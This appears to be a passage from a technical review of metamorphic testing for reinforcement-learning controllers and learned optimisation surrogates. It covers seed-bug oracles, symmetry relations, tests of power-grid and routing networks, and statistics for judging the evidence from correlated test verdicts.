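- **Basic seed-bug oracle:** If the controller fails from the state, try up to 500 slightly harder versions with the same seed. Report a seed-bug if the controller succeeds from any of them.
- **Extended seed-bug oracle:** If the controller succeeds from the state, try 500 slightly easier versions. Report every one from which it fails.
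- **Bug oracle:** Estimate the failure probability from 30 runs, do the same for up to 500 harder versions, and report a bug if any of them has a lower estimate.

The changes in difficulty have to be small, because a controller will rarely fail in one situation and succeed in a much harder one.

The method requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. It needs no labels, but it takes far more runs than a tester could carry out with a real drone.

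### Results in three games

Enişer tested neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in three simulated games. The numbers of seed-bugs are averages over eight 24-hour experiments with the basic oracle:

| Game | Task | Easier version | Seed-bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Drive along a two-lane road without a collision | One car fewer ahead | 73.5 |
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft on its legs | Lower ground | 34.6 |
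| BipedalWalker | Walk across rough ground without falling | Smoother ground | 13.3 |

Highway is simple enough that trying every possible sequence of actions gives the right answer. This search found 82.0 seed-bugs on average, so the basic oracle found about 90% of them. A rule that the controller should take the same action in the easier and harder versions found only 38.5 real seed-bugs.

In LunarLander, a search of the possible runs showed that at least half of the failures were unavoidable. A crash alone therefore doesn't show that the controller is at fault.

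The extended oracle found about 16,000 seed-bugs in Highway and 17,000 in LunarLander. These totals are a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the controllers have, because one state in the pool can contribute up to 500 similar cases. Variety in the pool also affects the count. When new states were not required to differ from earlier ones, the basic oracle found 261.0 seed-bugs in LunarLander, but they were more alike.

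The bug oracle reported 631.6 bugs in Highway, close to the 650.1 from an exact calculation, but some of the reported bugs may not be real. The proof guarantees that they are real only if the probabilities are exact, and 30 runs give a rough estimate. Suppose a controller fails 10% of the time, the lowest rate possible, and the added cars are too far away to matter. There is a 96% chance that it fails at least once in 30 runs from the original state. Each of the 500 "harder" versions has a 4% chance of showing no failures, so at least one almost certainly will, and the oracle will report a bug that doesn't exist. Using the same 30 seeds for every version would reduce this problem, as would repeating the comparison that led to the report with new seeds.

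Enişer argues that in all three games, the decisions that avoid a crash in the harder version also avoid one in the easier version. The argument is convincing for Highway, since the controller can drive as if the missing car were still there. But the same seed must produce the same traffic in both versions. If removing a car changes the random numbers used for the other cars, the controller may fail in the easier version through bad luck.

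The argument is weaker for the other two games. A spacecraft that repeats its old decisions will reach the height of the old surface and still have to descend further, with an engine whose force varies randomly. A robot that repeats the steps it took over bumps may well fall on flat ground. Walking differently would usually prevent the fall, but not always, because one of the bumps might have kept a stumbling robot upright. The relations probably hold in most cases, but the proof requires them to hold in every case that the tester counts.

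### Which physical changes make a task easier?

A good way to check a relation is to ask whether a controller in the easier case could imitate the harder one. If some available action always leads to the same next state as in the harder case, with the same gusts, the controller can reproduce any successful run. This guarantees that t relaxes s as long as the definition of success stays the same. Many changes that sound helpful fail this check:

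| Change | Does every solution carry over? |
|---|---|
| Fewer obstacles | Usually, unless an obstacle blocked the wind or served as a landmark |
| More fuel | Only if the extra weight doesn't matter |
| Stronger motor | Only if the controller can leave the extra torque unused |
| Lighter load | Not always, especially in wind |
| More friction | No, it helps with stopping but hinders moving |
| Later deadline | Yes for reaching a target, no for keeping a pole upright until time runs out |

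Enişer suggests extra fuel as a relaxation that a program could generate automatically. This works in a game where fuel has no weight. But if the falling drone carries another 0.2 kg of fuel, its weight rises from 10 to 12 N, and its greatest upward acceleration falls from 10 to (20 − 12)/1.2 ≈ 6.7 m/s². It then needs 2.7 m to stop instead of 1.8 m, so at a height of 2 m, the extra fuel makes an otherwise avoidable crash unavoidable. Extra charge in the same battery avoids this problem because it adds no noticeable weight.

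**Motor strength.** If the pendulum's torque limit rises from 5 to 8 N·m, the motor can still produce every torque it could before, so every earlier solution still works. But many controllers set torque as a fraction of the limit, so the same output would produce 60% more torque. The controller could scale down its output, but only if it can detect that the motor is stronger. If a spacecraft's engine can only be off or at full power, it can't reduce its thrust, so a stronger engine makes the spacecraft's corrections coarser. A stronger motor may also be heavier.

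**Load.** In still air, a lighter drone can copy a heavier one's motion by reducing its thrust in proportion to its weight, provided its motors can run that slowly. In wind, it may not be able to. Suppose a 2 kg drone may tilt by at most 5° and has to hold its position against a sideways force of 1 N. The drone weighs about 20 N, so at that tilt the thrust that supports it also pushes sideways with 20 × tan 5° = 1.75 N, which is enough. After the drone drops a 1 kg load, the sideways push falls to 0.87 N, and the wind carries the drone away.

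More friction can make a task easier or harder. A 1 kg cart rolling at 2 m/s coasts for 2 m against a friction force of 1 N, but for only 1 m against 2 N, so the extra friction prevents a collision with a wall 1.5 m ahead. But if the cart is at rest and its motor can push with only 1.5 N, friction of 2 N keeps it from reaching a target. Except in tasks that involve sliding, more grip between tyres and the road usually makes a task easier, because it lets a car brake, turn and accelerate harder without forcing it to.

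### Cart Pole and current testing tools

*Gimitest* applies the method of Eniser and colleagues to Cart Pole, in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A smaller starting angle of the pole counts as easier. The test found over 100 cases where the controller succeeded from the larger angle but failed from the smaller one.

These cases are bugs only if a smaller angle is easier, which also depends on how fast the pole is turning. Near upright, and with the cart standing still, the angle θ roughly follows θ̈ = ω²θ. If ω = 3 per second, a pole at 0.2 rad that is turning back toward upright at 0.6 rad/s slows down and comes to rest upright without any help. A pole at 0.05 rad turning at the same velocity is harder to balance, because it swings past upright in under a tenth of a second and falls the other way.

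The cart's position and motion also matter. If it is rolling towards the right end of its track, the controller has to push it left, which tips the pole to the right. The controller has room to do this if the pole already leans left, but not if it is upright. The relation is much more reliable if the cart and pole both start at rest in the middle of the track. *Gimitest* does not mention these conditions, so some of the 100 cases may be false alarms.

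The tool is useful for running such tests because the tester doesn't have to rewrite the simulator. It supports Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two common collections of simulated tasks, and can also search for failures. It can't yet run tests in parallel.

Many other tools look for crashes without checking whether they were avoidable. In one of *Gimitest*'s examples, three search methods vary the strength and direction of an initial push on the lunar spacecraft and count every crash as a fault. The controller did especially badly when the push was down and to the right, but perhaps no controller could have recovered from some of those pushes. MDPFuzz relies on limits that the tester sets by hand to exclude hopeless situations. Enişer points out that such limits are hard to choose for complicated tasks and may also exclude interesting cases.

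### Building the relations automatically

In classical planning, a program can work out which situations are easier. Classical planning problems, such as delivering packages by truck, have a finite set of states, actions with exactly known effects and costs, and no randomness. The goal is to find the plan with the lowest total cost. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) searched for bugs in learned controllers for such problems. They defined a bug as a state where the controller finds a plan that doesn't have the lowest possible cost, or finds no plan although one exists.

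*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) derives metamorphic relations from the problem description, using simulation between states. State t simulates state s if every action possible in s is also possible in t, and the state it leads to from t simulates the state it leads to from s. A program thus carries out the imitation check from the physical examples.

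They also measure how much easier t is. Let h*(s) be the cost of the cheapest plan from s. A dominance function D gives a guaranteed lower bound on the difference:

D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t)

To compute it, the program splits the problem into small parts, calculates a bound for each part, and adds them up. If c(s) is the cost of the controller's own plan from s, then t is a bug whenever

c(t) > c(s) − D(s, t).

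This holds because c(s) is at least h*(s), so the right-hand side is at least h*(t). For example, suppose t is easier than s by at least 3, and the controller's plan from s costs 20. Some plan from t must then cost 17 or less, so if the controller's plan from t costs 18, it reveals a bug even though it costs less than the plan from s. D can also be negative. If t is harder than s by at most 2, some plan from t must cost 22 or less, so a controller plan that costs 23 reveals a bug.

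Eisenhut and colleagues use this in two ways. One oracle changes a single variable of the test state, such as the position of one truck, and compares the controller's plans from up to ten such altered states. The other remembers the lowest known cost for every state it has seen and uses D to pass each improvement on to other states. They tested both on neural networks in nine kinds of planning problem. The table gives the percentage of test states that each method showed to be bugs in four of them:

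| Problem | Altered states | Shared costs | Planning tools | Shared costs, short search and planning tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Comparing states found many bugs in some problems and almost none in others. Conventional planning tools, which search directly for a lower-cost plan, found more in all four, but they were generally slower. In three of the nine problems, they took over half an hour to find more bugs than the version that combines shared costs with a short search. Using everything together was the most reliable.

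This approach needs an exact description of every action, which nobody has for a drone in gusty air. A more recent idea might be easier to transfer. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) compare a controller with versions of itself saved during training. If any saved version does better from a state, that state is a bug, and the tester doesn't have to decide which situation is easier. In their planning experiments, this method was competitive with the best existing oracles and worked best in combination with them. It will miss any fault that all the saved versions share.

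### Repairing a controller with the bugs

Developers can train the controller further on a situation where a bug was found this way, even if they don't know what the right action was. Eniser, Lin and colleagues, in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, tested controllers repeatedly during training and started some of the later training runs from situations where they had found bugs. They used these starting points more often when the reward was steady than when it was changing quickly, to keep the controller from forgetting the ordinary task.

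Their oracle runs the controller several times from an easier and a harder situation, and reports a bug only if the easier one gives a lower reward every time. This rule is stricter than comparing two averages. If the two situations are equally good and ties are rare, the supposedly easier one would give a lower reward in all of ten comparisons only about once in 1,000 cases.

Among controllers with similar rewards, the training clearly reduced the number of bugs in two of the six games, LunarLander and a highway driving game. It helped slightly in two others and gave mixed results in the last two, including BipedalWalker. It also produced high-reward controllers somewhat less often. However, the researchers counted bugs in the same pool of situations that supplied the extra starting points, so the controllers may have improved mainly on those situations. A separate pool would have given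 a fairer test.

Developers can also use the bugs to choose between several finished controllers. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues saved every version of a planning network during training and picked the one that solved the most validation problems. They used the share of other states solved and the number of bugs mostly to break ties. In Miconic, an elevator planning problem, the chosen network solved all 70 test problems on average, compared with 48.8 for a standard rule that looks only at the training problems. But choosing by solved validation problems alone gave 66.0, and in another problem, Spanner, it solved 81.8 of 84, compared with 73.0 for the method that included bugs. Most of the improvement seems to come from using separate validation problems. Using the bugs to decide which versions to keep training had mixed results.

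## What a violation proves when several answers are right

When the mirrored drone commanded 4° on one side of its target and 2.5° on the other, at least one of the commands was wrong by 0.75° or more. This assumes that each situation has only one right answer. Many control problems have several, so two outputs can disagree and both be right.

### Left or right of the pillar

Suppose a drone has to reach a target 8 m ahead, and a pillar stands halfway. The drone can pass 1 m to the left or right of the pillar's centre, and both routes are equally long, so a controller that always goes left is optimal. The mirrored scene is identical to the original, so the controller goes left in the follow-up run too, and mirroring that path back puts it on the right. The two paths are then 2 m apart beside the pillar, and the test reports a large violation even though the controller made no mistake.

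The hanging pendulum posed the same problem, since no fixed command could both preserve the symmetry and favour one direction. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) states the general rule that an equivariant function's output must be at least as symmetric as its input. For the drone, that leaves only paths along the centre line, so it passes the mirror test whether it stops in front of the pillar or flies into it.

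*Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) calls such situations neutral states, and points out that a perfectly symmetric controller can't leave them without an outside disturbance. With such a controller, a humanoid robot about to take its first step can't raise just one foot. It could jump with both legs, but would land in another neutral state.

Developers have found ways around this. Su, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, give the controller a signal for the rhythm of its steps. Mirroring also changes this signal, so a robot standing still is no longer its own mirror image. *SWAP* (2026), a paper on robots that do parkour, requires the controller to choose mirrored actions whenever several actions are equally good. A violation would then show that the controller broke this design rule, but not that its action was worse.

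Problems also arise near a neutral state. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu et al., 2024) proves that for some tasks, every continuous controller fails from at least one starting point. Suppose a ring of starting points surrounds a pillar, and the controller must steer from each of them to the same target. A continuous controller sends neighbouring points along neighbouring paths, so the ring stays a closed loop, like a rubber band, as the points move. For every point to reach the target, the loop would have to shrink to a single point, which it can't do without passing through the pillar, so at least one starting point must lead to a crash.

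Zou and colleagues confirmed this with a mobile robot moving at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle. A continuous controller avoided the obstacle when the robot started to one side but hit it when the robot started in the centre. A controller that could switch abruptly between left and right avoided it from every starting position they tried. In a similar simulation, the dangerous starting positions spanned less than a centimetre, so random tests would rarely find them. A tester should therefore skip the mirror comparison near neutral states but still run the controller there and look for crashes.

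The two routes can be almost equally good even when the drone starts off the centre line. If it starts 0.1 m to the right, going left around the pillar adds only about 5 cm to a flight of more than 8 m. A controller that goes left is slightly suboptimal, but few engineers would call this a fault. The number of right answers therefore depends on how close to optimal an answer has to be.

Goals can also conflict. *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, by Zhang, Song and colleagues, describes two acceptable controllers that balance a pendulum. One takes 10 seconds on average and overshoots by up to 15°, while the other takes 15 seconds but never overshoots by more than 5°. A controller that behaved like the first when the pendulum leaned left and like the second when it leaned right would violate the mirror relation, even though it behaved acceptably on both sides. Zhang's later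 thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Test Oracles for Control-CPS and Reinforcement Learning Software* (2026), gives the example of a flight from Hong Kong to New York, which has infinitely many acceptable routes.

### How symmetric are trained controllers?

Su and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots on tasks such as pushing doors and walking on their hind legs. An ordinary network learned an uneven gait and turned differently to the left and right. A network with built-in symmetry walked and turned symmetrically. It also consistently performed better in simulation, so the ordinary network's asymmetry was probably a weakness rather than a harmless choice between equally good gaits.

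But making a controller more symmetric doesn't always improve it. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) compares two ways of encouraging symmetry, using a climbing four-legged robot and a cart that balances a pole. Adding mirrored training data gave the highest reward. Penalizing asymmetric actions also made the controller more symmetric, but it learned more slowly and performed worse. The paper notes that the penalty favors equivalent actions in equivalent states regardless of how much reward they earn.

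In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) looked for symmetry inside networks trained with two common methods. DQN learns to predict how much future reward each action will bring, while PPO adjusts the choice of actions directly. Networks trained with each method learned to navigate a maze with six left-or-right choices. The researchers then measured how similar each network's internal activity was for different pairs of positions.

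The DQN network had similar activity in positions that were equivalent by symmetry, but the PPO network did not. Its activity was similar in positions that required the same action. A third method, which collects data like PPO but predicts rewards like DQN, gave results like DQN's, which suggests that the difference comes from what the network learns to predict. DQN's activity was also more similar between mirrored states than PPO's when balancing a pole and playing Pong, though the effect was weaker in Pong.

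These results don't show how often either network would fail a mirror test, so a tester still has to compare the actions themselves. Both networks solved the maze despite the difference in their internal activity. In pole balancing, mirrored states require opposite actions, so a network with identical internal activity in both states would choose the wrong action in one of them.

### A lower bound on the error

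*Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (Nair, Peng and Ravindran, 2026) extends the drone's 0.75° argument to problems with several right answers. Let y₁ be the source output, y₂ the follow-up output after mapping it back, δ the distance between them, and D the largest distance between any two right answers. If the relation is valid, right answers to the follow-up map back to right answers to the source, so y₁ and y₂ can both be compared with the source's right answers.

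Let c₁ be the right answer nearest to y₁, at a distance e₁, and c₂ the right answer nearest to y₂, at a distance e₂. By the triangle inequality, going from y₁ to y₂ by way of c₁ and c₂ can't be shorter than going directly:

δ ≤ e₁ + ‖c₁ − c₂‖ + e₂ ≤ e₁ + D + e₂

The two errors therefore add up to at least δ − D, and the larger one is at least half of that:

max(e₁, e₂) ≥ (δ − D)/2

Suppose the outputs differ by δ = 0.30. If there is only one right answer (D = 0), at least one output is wrong by 0.15 or more. If right answers can differ by up to 0.25 (D = 0.25), the bound falls to 0.025. If they can differ by 0.30 (D = 0.30), the violation proves nothing about the error, because both outputs could be right.

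Improving the bound requires knowing more about the right answers. For example, if the right answers are 0 and 0.25 and the outputs are −0.025 and 0.275, the outputs differ by 0.30 and each is wrong by exactly 0.025.

Where the drone passes the pillar, right answers can be up to D = 2 m apart, so a mismatch of 2 m or less does not prove that either answer is wrong. Suppose the drone passes 1 m to the left in one run and flies straight into the pillar in the other. The second answer is clearly wrong, but the mismatch is only 1 m. The bound cannot detect this error because it depends only on how far apart the right answers are and does not account for the pillar blocking every path between them.

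Comparing costs avoids this problem, because all optimal answers have the same cost, however different they look. If both answers are feasible, meaning that they meet all the constraints, neither can have a lower cost than the optimum, so the higher cost must exceed the optimum by at least the difference between the two. If the drone flies 8.25 m in one run and 8.75 m in the mirrored run, the second path is at least 0.5 m longer than necessary, whichever side it takes.

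### Thirteen ways to describe the same power grid

Nair and colleagues, at Boston Consulting Group's AI Science Institute, mainly tested surrogates that plan the operation of power grids. A grid operator has to decide how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost without overloading lines or pushing voltages out of range. Conventional solvers can calculate this, but a trained network is faster.

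Each of these networks receives a description of the grid and proposes generator settings and voltages. The networks don't run in a closed loop, and the tests did not apply their proposals to a grid or feed new observations back to them. The results are therefore comparable to tests of single actions and don't show how errors would develop over time.

*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, an earlier paper by two of the researchers (Peng and Nair, 2026), tests thirteen relations. Each changes how a file describes the grid without changing the problem to be solved.

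| What changes | Relations | How to compare the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering and order | Renumber the components; renumber the buses; reorder a table's rows | Undo the renumbering |
| Stored direction | Swap a line's two ends; describe a transformer from its other side | Directly |
| Conventions | Move the zero point for voltage angles; do this in several separate grids; rescale a voltage field that doesn't affect the solution | Use the same zero point for angles |
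| Components | Split a generator or load in two; split a line in two; add a component that does nothing; record a load as a negative generator | Add up the parts and ignore additions |
| Extra grid | Add an unconnected grid to the file | Ignore the extra grid |

Some relations require careful calculation. Suppose a generator producing power p costs c₂p² + c₁p + c₀. To split it into two that each produce p/2, the tester must double c₂, keep c₁ and halve c₀:

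2 × [2c₂(p/2)² + c₁(p/2) + c₀/2] = c₂p² + c₁p + c₀

The total cost is unchanged. But if c₂ were negative, dividing the power unevenly would be cheaper than dividing it equally, and the relation would fail. The researchers therefore allow the split only if c₂ is zero or positive.

Nair and colleagues also used a conventional solver to check the sampled pairs of inputs. They kept a pair only if the solver succeeded on both versions, the two costs agreed to within one part in a billion, and a separate check confirmed that both solutions met the constraints. This left 6,370 of 6,385 pairs, and all 15 rejected pairs involved splitting a generator in the smallest grid.

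This is a strong check, but it uses the solver that the surrogate is supposed to replace. If the solver has already solved both problems, the tester can also compare the surrogate's outputs with the solutions directly. When ground truth is scarce, the approach is more useful if the tester proves the relations mathematically and checks only a sample with the solver, as Peng and Nair did. Nair and colleagues did not test whether their method takes less effort or is more effective than ordinary accuracy checks.

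### How far apart are the right answers?

The error bound requires D, which is hard to calculate for a power grid, so the researchers estimated it in two ways. For one estimate, they ran the solver from 27 different starting points on each of 15 scenarios and compared the best solutions. These differed by at most 0.000024 in any one setting, or 0.00038 on the largest grid. The true D could be larger if the solver missed some solutions.

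With this estimate, the bound was positive in 105 of the 106 failing combinations of released model, grid and relation. The exception involved renumbering components on the largest grid, where the mismatch was small enough to fall within the range of the solver's own answers.

The second method replaces the constraints with looser ones that are easier to analyse. Every optimal solution also meets the looser constraints, so the resulting range should not underestimate D. With this more cautious estimate, the bound was positive in 55 of the 106 combinations. Even these 55 are not certain, because the researchers calculated the ranges numerically and did not prove them exact.

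A simpler check showed that the predictions were wrong. The power flowing into each bus must equal the power flowing out, and none of the 7,140 different predictions the researchers checked met this requirement. Each had an imbalance of more than 51 megawatts, or the equivalent in reactive power, at at least one bus. Reactive power is the part of the flow that supports voltage instead of delivering energy.

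No prediction was right, so the number of right answers doesn't matter here. A tester with access to a physical check like this should use it first. The metamorphic tests still helped find out what had gone wrong.

### Testing networks that have learned nothing

Peng and Nair tested 17 configurations, each with a network and the software that prepares its input. Two used trained models released by their developers, Microsoft's GridSFM-Open and Argonne National Laboratory's LUMINA-2M. The other 15 used untrained networks with random weights.

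Every configuration failed at least six of the thirteen relations. The same six failed in every configuration: the three that change conventions, the one that splits components, the one that adds inactive components, and the one that records loads as generators. Even with a tolerance 1,000 times as large, every configuration failed at least four relations.

Peng and Nair also compared the two released models with untrained copies that had random weights. In a summary across five grids, each trained model passed and failed the same relations as its untrained copies. The failures can't have come from training, since they were there before it began, though training usually made the mismatches larger, typically by a factor of 6 to 8. But untrained networks can give nearly the same output for every input, so their smaller mismatches don't make them better models.

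Nair and colleagues found much the same in their larger study, which used five grids with 14 to 4,661 buses. GridSFM-Open failed each of the thirteen relations on at least one grid. Its untrained version failed all but one, and the untrained version of LUMINA-2M had exactly the same pattern of failures as the trained one.

A tester could easily do the same with a drone's controller. If untrained copies of the network always pass the mirror test, the design probably guarantees symmetry, and a pass by the trained network is little evidence of what it has learned. If the untrained copies fail, the design doesn't guarantee symmetry, but the network might still learn it during training.

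Some failures were rounding errors, which Nair and colleagues identified by repeating tests with more precise arithmetic. In 36 of 53 combinations of model and relation, the mismatch shrank to the level expected from rounding. In the other 17, it hardly changed. A third trained model, GENCO, initially failed all thirteen relations, but failed only eight with the more precise arithmetic.

### From a violation to a bug

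The 0.30 in the worked example comes from a real test, in which renumbering the buses of a 14-bus grid changed one of GridSFM-Open's reactive-power predictions by 0.30 units, or 30 megavolt-amperes. To find the cause, the researchers compared the model's internal calculations for the two numberings and replaced parts of one with the corresponding parts of the other.

The researchers traced the problem to the software that prepares the input. It gives each line on a closed loop a plus or minus sign that depends on the bus numbers, and the renumbering flipped 13 of 25 signs. After they changed the software to use each line's stored direction, the mismatch fell from 0.296 to less than a millionth without any retraining.

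Peng and Nair also found an indexing bug in the released code. The software joins a list of lines and a list of transformers, then looks up each item by its position in the combined list. It should shift the transformers' positions by the number of lines, but it shifts them by the number of lists. In a grid with 17 lines, for example, the first transformer should be item 18, but a shift of one would make it item 2, which is a line. The network then receives that line's data instead of the transformer's, and reordering the lines changes which data it receives.

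An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss such a bug, because the network trained on the faulty data and may have adapted to it. Reordering the rows exposed the bug by changing a prediction on the 14-bus grid by 0.60 units, although row order has no physical meaning.

After these repairs, GridSFM-Open passed the tests that renumbered buses and reordered rows, but it still failed ten other relations. Nair and colleagues also checked whether the repairs had made the predictions less accurate, and could rule out an increase in error of more than 10% on only one of four grids. Accuracy didn't necessarily fall on the other three, but a developer would probably want to retrain the model after such a repair.

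### Routes that depend on which way is up

Nair and colleagues also tested networks that plan routes. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city and returns to the start. Rotating or reflecting the map doesn't change any distances, so the length of the best tour should stay the same. The researchers compared tour lengths instead of the tours, so two different tours of equal length counted as a pass.

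They tested a network called POMO on 1,000 maps of each size:

| Cities | Tests violating the rotation and reflection relation | Average excess over the shortest tour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7% | 0.023% |
| 50 | 50.1% | 0.126% |
| 100 | 89.5% | 0.348% |

Because every tour is feasible, each violation proves that the longer tour is not optimal. But the violation rate makes the tours look much worse than they are. With 100 cities, POMO rarely finds an optimal tour, so rotating the map nearly always changes the length of the tour it finds slightly. A user who cares about total distance would probably accept tours that are 0.35% longer than optimal on average.

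Running POMO on all eight orientations of the map and keeping the shortest tour removes nearly all these violations. Adding a second city at the same location as an existing one should not affect the tour's length either, but it still changed the length in 23% of tests with 100 cities.

The route tests also show why checking the answers to both problems is not enough. One relation adds a city at the midpoint of a leg of the best tour, which should not make the tour longer because the new city is already on the route. But the solver rounds distances to whole numbers, so a leg of length 7.2 rounds to 7, while its two halves of 3.6 each round to 4, totaling 8. With 100 cities, the researchers had to reject 42% of these tests, even though an exact solver had found the best tour for both maps.

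Another experiment tested DIFUSCO, a network that selects as many points as possible from a graph such that no two are connected. Adding a separate, unconnected graph should not change the number of points selected from the original, but it did in 35.6% of tests. The network scaled its scores across all the points at once, so the added graph affected the scores in the original. Scaling the scores separately for each connected part removed all the violations in the tested graphs.

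### Training on the transformed grids

Peng and Nair tried using the same relations to train better models. They trained four types of network on 2,000 examples from a 500-bus grid, with and without transformed inputs, and repeated each training three times. In the training with transformed inputs, each example had a 50% chance of being transformed by one of the relations.

| Network | Change in error on transformed inputs | Change in typical mismatch |
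|---|---|---|
| Basic graph network | +3.2% | −30.1% |
| With raw spectral coordinates | −87.0% | −16.2% |
| With random-walk features | −1.1% | −36.1% |
| LUMINA | −41.9% | −70.8% |

Augmentation lowered the error on transformed inputs in three of the four networks, but the largest improvement is misleading. The network that improved most uses spectral coordinates, which describe where each bus sits in the grid, and the software calculated them differently in training and testing. On a separate set of examples, the unaugmented network's error was 0.0125 with the original calculation and 0.0885 with the other. Augmentation mostly made the network less sensitive to this change and hardly improved accuracy under its training conditions.

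LUMINA's result is more convincing, but its error on untransformed inputs rose by 3.0%. The typical mismatch fell in all four networks but remained between 563 and 1,260 times the tolerance. Results on some relations also got worse.

Augmentation also reduced physical constraint violations in all four networks, but every prediction remained physically infeasible. The network with random-walk features came closest to balancing the power at every bus, but in the worst 5% of scenarios its largest imbalance was at least about 3,350 megawatts, down from about 5,180 without augmentation.

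## How much the tests say when labels are few

When a controller passes every relation, it may be free of faults, or the tests may have been unable to find them. How much a pass should reassure a tester depends on how often a faulty controller would have passed too. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If the odds of a fault are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't, then

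odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | fault) / P(pass | no fault).

Suppose a tester puts the probability of a fault at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. If the tests catch half of all faults and never raise false alarms, a pass halves the odds and lowers the probability to 33%. If every controller passes, faulty or not, a pass leaves the probability at 50%.

### Tests that can't fail

A controller that ignores its input and always tilts the drone 1° to the right passes every invariance test, because its output never changes. New lighting, a shifted map origin and an extra object in the background all leave the command at 1°. A controller that barely reacts to its input will also pass most of these tests.

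Comparing outputs for unrelated inputs can show whether passing a test is weak evidence. If the tolerance is 0.5° and the commands for two randomly chosen log entries agree that closely in 90% of cases, agreement between a source input and its follow-up is little evidence that the controller is correct. The tester then needs a tighter tolerance or a relation that requires the output to change by some minimum amount.

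Built-in symmetry has the same effect on a mirror test. Let h be any network and g the mirroring. Developers can make a controller symmetric by averaging the network's command with the mirrored command for the mirrored state:

π(s) = ½ [h(s) + g h(gs)]

Because mirroring twice changes nothing, replacing s with gs swaps the two terms and mirrors them. The averaged controller therefore satisfies π(gs) = gπ(s) for any original controller h, even one with random weights, and always passes the mirror test. In the drone example, averaging replaces the commands of 4° and 2.5° with 3.25° towards the target on both sides, which removes the violation. But if 4° was correct, the controller was right on one side before averaging and is now wrong by 0.75° on both.

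### Training on the test

Training can have a similar effect without guaranteeing a pass. For one of their methods, Zhen and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective, which is the average over recorded states of

‖π(gs) − gπ(s)‖².

This penalty is the square of the mismatch that a mirror test measures, so a pass is little more informative than it is after training on mirrored data. The result isn't completely predetermined, because Zhen and colleagues steadily reduce the penalty's weight to zero by the end of training, so asymmetries can return. In another of their methods, they apply the symmetry only to the network that estimates future reward and don't constrain the controller, so a mirror test of that controller is more informative.

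A controller can also become more symmetric by losing an ability. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to develop varied movements without a specific task. When they added mirrored copies of all the recorded experience, the robot learned to turn equally well in both directions, whereas robots trained without the copies often favoured one. But the mirrored data suppressed another skill the researchers tried to teach, lifting the feet one at a time. Without the mirrored data, the robot learned to lift one foot but not the other three. A mirror test of this skill would pass the robot that can't lift any foot and fail the one that can lift one.

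The obvious remedy is for developers to decide before training which relations to use for augmentation and which to hold back for testing, much as they set aside part of a dataset. The held-out relations must not follow from the others. For example, a drone controller that is exactly symmetric under left-right and front-back mirroring is also symmetric under a half turn, because a half turn is one mirroring followed by the other. A time shift or a change of scale does not follow from mirroring, so either would make a better held-out test.

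Developers can also keep some situations out of the training data. If the mirrored training data came from calm flights, a mirror test on states from fast manoeuvres still shows whether the controller respects the symmetry beyond that data. Neither precaution replaces a check that is independent of the relations. In the power-grid training experiment, augmentation reduced the typical mismatch in all four networks, yet every prediction remained physically infeasible.

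### Three thousand checks from sixty runs

Follow-ups are easy to generate, so a tester can collect thousands of verdicts from a few recorded runs. But verdicts from the same source run tend to agree. If a controller handles a certain gust badly, it will probably violate the rotation relation at 10°, 20° and 30°, and all three violations will reflect the same weakness.

The usual correction comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. Let N be the number of sources, m the number of follow-ups for each, and ρ the correlation between two verdicts from the same source. This correlation is 0 if such verdicts are no more alike than verdicts from different sources, and 1 if they always agree. For estimating the overall violation rate, the checks are worth

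N m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 60 source runs, 50 follow-ups each and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 3,000 / 25.5 ≈ 118. Most of the benefit comes from the first few follow-ups:

| Follow-ups per source | Total checks | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 300 | 100 |
| 10 | 600 | 109 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 118 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 120 |

Ignoring this makes results look far too precise. If 10% of the 3,000 checks find violations, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of 1.1 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 5.4 points.

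When each log entry has many follow-ups, even a weak correlation between their results greatly reduces how much information the tests provide. The crane study's 143,750 tests came from 625 log entries with 230 follow-ups each. If the correlation within a log entry were only 0.1, those tests would provide about as much information as 6,000 independent tests.

A simple way to avoid the mistake is to calculate one number per source, such as the share of its follow-ups that violate the relation, and base all the statistics on those 60 numbers. The sources also have to be independent. Sixty states recorded 0.02 seconds apart in one flight are almost identical. If the 60 states come from six flights, the tester should use a sample size of six.

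Extra follow-ups are still useful for finding faults, since a weakness may show up at only one angle, but they add little information about how common violations are.

### What zero violations rule out

Suppose none of the 60 sources produces a violation. If a fraction p of all sources would produce at least one, the chance of missing them all is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%,

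so the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of sources would produce a violation. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of sources. Dividing by the 3,000 checks instead would give 0.1%, which is unjustified. To get the bound down to 1%, the tester would need 299 independent sources.

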